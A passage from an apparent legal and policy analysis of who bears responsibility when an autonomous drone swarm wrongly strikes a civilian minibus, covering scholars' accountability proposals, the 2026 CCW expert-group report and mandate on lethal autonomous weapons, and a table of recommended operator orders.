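Her argument is stronger for wartime software than for a weapon designed years earlier. Suppose a company updates the recognition software every week for a unit at the front, and its engineers have watched recordings of the swarm hitting civilian cars. Their work is closely connected to the war, and they know about the danger. The mental element is still a serious obstacle, because an engineer who released the update believing that an operator would check every target didn't intend to kill civilians and might not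 even have been reckless. In Variant C, a prosecutor would need evidence that the engineers knew the swarm would send more announcements than anyone could review and hid this from the armed forces.

Gaeta mentions another possible basis for a charge in Article 36 of AP I, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If this duty also bound the individuals who develop or acquire the weapon, they might be criminally liable for a serious failure to carry it out. She presents this as an idea that lawyers have yet to explore, and a court would hesitate to convict anyone for breaching a duty that the treaty gives to states.

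A civil claim against the manufacturer may not succeed either. Relatives of the airliner's passengers also sued companies that had helped build the Vincennes's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims. It reasoned that Congress didn't want anyone to owe a duty of reasonable care to people the armed forces use force against in combat. Developers are therefore more likely to answer under contract to the military that bought the software than to the families of those killed.

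### Settling responsibility before launch

Several writers prefer to decide who is responsible for a strike before the swarm takes off. They disagree about which decision matters most, so they would direct an investigator of Variant C to different people.

Bo wants states to accept a treaty duty to keep human control over autonomous weapons. An operator would then have both the legal duty and the practical means to stop an unlawful attack. In Variant C, the state would have broken the treaty by giving one person ten seconds to review twelve targets. The operator still couldn't be guilty of failing to review them all.

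A state might install little more than a veto button and claim to comply, so the treaty would have to specify how much time and information an operator needs. The proposal would also make operators the obvious people to prosecute, because once they have real control, they can no longer argue that they couldn't have stopped the strike. This is fair only if the control works as well in battle as it did in the test.

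Michael Carey, who heads an American organisation that works on AI governance, argues in a piece for the Lieber Institute that control over each strike can't be the main safeguard, because jamming and the number of targets destroy the conditions it needs. He says an operator who approves targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". A veto system doesn't require even that approval, since the strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

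Carey would attach responsibility to two decisions that a commander can make slowly. One is the choice of program, which covers the types of target the drones may attack, the rules they follow and how much autonomy they have. The other is the choice of map, in which the commander would divide the area into cells, give each one a risk level and a limit on autonomy, and set a time when the permission expires. Each system would also need a certified rating for what it can do reliably. The drones would carry the map and change behaviour when they crossed a boundary, even without a radio link. When a permission expired, they would switch to their most restrictive mode.

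For Variant C, an investigator would ask who had classified the cell where the minibus was travelling, and whether the software's rating was justified. If the cell contained a road that civilians used, the commander who approved the cell for autonomous strikes would be held responsible for the deaths. If the tests had made the software look more accurate than it was, the people who certified it would share the blame. The operator would bear little responsibility, because the scheme doesn't rely on reviewing each strike.

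This allocates responsibility clearly and would work just as well in Variant D. But a minibus travelling at 60 km/h crosses a five-kilometre cell in five minutes, so a cell that was empty at launch may not be empty forty minutes later. Carey accepts that the main work is keeping the classifications right as the battle moves. Permissions near roads would have to expire quickly, which gives up some of the freedom that makes a swarm useful.

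Burak Oktenli, another contributor to the Lieber Institute's site, wants the legal review under Article 36 to cover the rule by which the drones combine their readings into one decision. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to identify where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. A reviewer who checked this for a burst of twelve announcements would have found no human judgement behind at least eleven of the strikes.

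Under his proposal, the state would answer for Variant C if it had approved the swarm without asking. If the reviewers had approved it for only one announcement at a time, responsibility would move to whoever changed the setting or ignored the limit. He also wants a record that nobody can alter, showing when the drones' sensors disagreed, how confident the software was and whether its conclusion shifted back and forth. He warns that such a record can be consistent and still wrong, for example if an enemy has been feeding the swarm false information for weeks, so the unit also has to check the data going into the system.

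His proposal needs no new treaty for the states that have joined AP I, which makes it the easiest of these to adopt. Its weakness is that the state reviews its own weapon, usually in secret, so the families might never learn what the reviewers asked.

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives" in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can write down what treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves. Commanders would similarly authorise a system's actions in advance, after proper deliberation, for situations that develop too fast to think through. A directive for the swarm could require the drones to hold fire when several targets appear together and announce them one by one. If it instead allowed them to strike all twelve, whoever had approved it would be responsible for the strike on the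 minibus.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect, since patients accept risks for themselves while a commander accepts them for strangers in a minibus. A directive also can't cover every situation, but twelve targets at once is clearly foreseeable for a swarm of thirty drones, and writing the directive would force someone to decide what should happen then.

These proposals can work together. A treaty could require real control, a legal review could test whether the swarm allows it, and a map and directive could limit each mission. For Variant C, combining Carey's map with Oktenli's review seems the most promising, because both apply to people who had time to think and who leave a record of their decisions.

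### What states agreed in 2026

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on these systems adopted a non-binding report with a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument.

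*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the group's description of these weapons, which must be "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with fatal results, without the operator intervening. The invented swarm seems to qualify because it is capable of striking without any action by the operator, whether or not the operator could have vetoed the strike. A few hours before the adoption, the group's chair explained that "capable" applies to the whole description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he added that a weapon isn't exempt merely because humans chose the category of target, if the system itself decides which objects in that category to attack. Enemy military vehicles are such a category.

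The report's wording on human control changed noticeably from the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary to ensure compliance with international law, particularly IHL. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", which leaves it slightly unclear who or what exercises the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both terms. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text clarified that humans exercise the control.

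The chair presented the adopted report a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final scope as international humanitarian law alone. It also lists what the final text omits: ethical considerations and references to design and development, all of which were in the December draft, and later additions on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how the swarm came to choose the minibus, would have mattered to an investigator.

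The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states "must ensure individual accountability" through a responsible chain of human command. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the first idea was still in the draft of September 3, when Peru praised it. The chair also listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the elements that the group adopted. But by September 3 he had removed a paragraph telling states not to make or transfer weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, after some delegations objected to its treaty-like language.

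None of this creates a new duty that a prosecutor could accuse the operator of breaching. Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. A state could therefore accept the report and still maintain that a ten-second veto window is enough.

### The mandate until 2028

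The CCW's member states met again in November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Early on November 21, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument, possibly a binding protocol, and recommend what legal force it should have, as Anews reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

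The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. They prefer national guidelines, and the United States also wanted flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The American objection is partly about definitions. In 2025, the US delegation argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that IHL doesn't require and that states interpret differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing IHL duties and practical measures for meeting them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new limits. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes.

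Far more states support a treaty than oppose one. By September, 76 states backed negotiations, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128). In October, a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a result. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

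The ICRC said it regretted the November outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. In August, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. This restriction would still let a swarm hunt troop carriers, so it wouldn't by itself protect a minibus that the software mistook for one. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would help more if the swarm's designers knew that it often made this mistake.

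For Variant C, the disagreement about legal force matters less than what the rules require. A binding treaty that required "human control" without defining it would leave the operator in roughly the same position as now. The December draft was more useful because it directed states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system may undertake on its own. A limit on engagements could have prevented twelve simultaneous strikes, even if it came from a voluntary text that a state had copied into its own regulations.

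### What an operator's orders should contain

Any state can give its operators clear written orders without waiting for 2028. The table lists five points the orders should settle, with an example for the minibus mission.

| Point | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Whether the operator must check every target, and how much doubt requires a veto | Check every announced vehicle, and veto unless reasonably certain that it is military |
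| Maximum load | How many announcements one operator may have open at once, and how much time each needs | One at a time, with eight seconds for the review after subtracting link delays, plus time to notice it and press the button |
| Default on overload | What the swarm does if it exceeds that load or the link becomes too slow | Hold fire and queue the targets, except for vehicles that the commander has confirmed are firing on friendly troops |
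| Right to abort | When the operator may stop the whole swarm without asking | Whenever a strike is about to go ahead without the required review, with no punishment for an honest mistake |
| Records | What the unit keeps, and who can see it | Screen recordings, announcements, vetoes, link delays and overload reports, with a copy outside the unit that the defence can use |

The launch commander should sign the orders and check before each flight that the swarm's settings match them. An operator can't carry out an order to review every target if the software can still announce twelve at once and strike them all ten seconds later. If the commander departs from the orders for an urgent mission, the record should include the reason and the commander's name, so that the operator's name isn't the only one an investigator finds.
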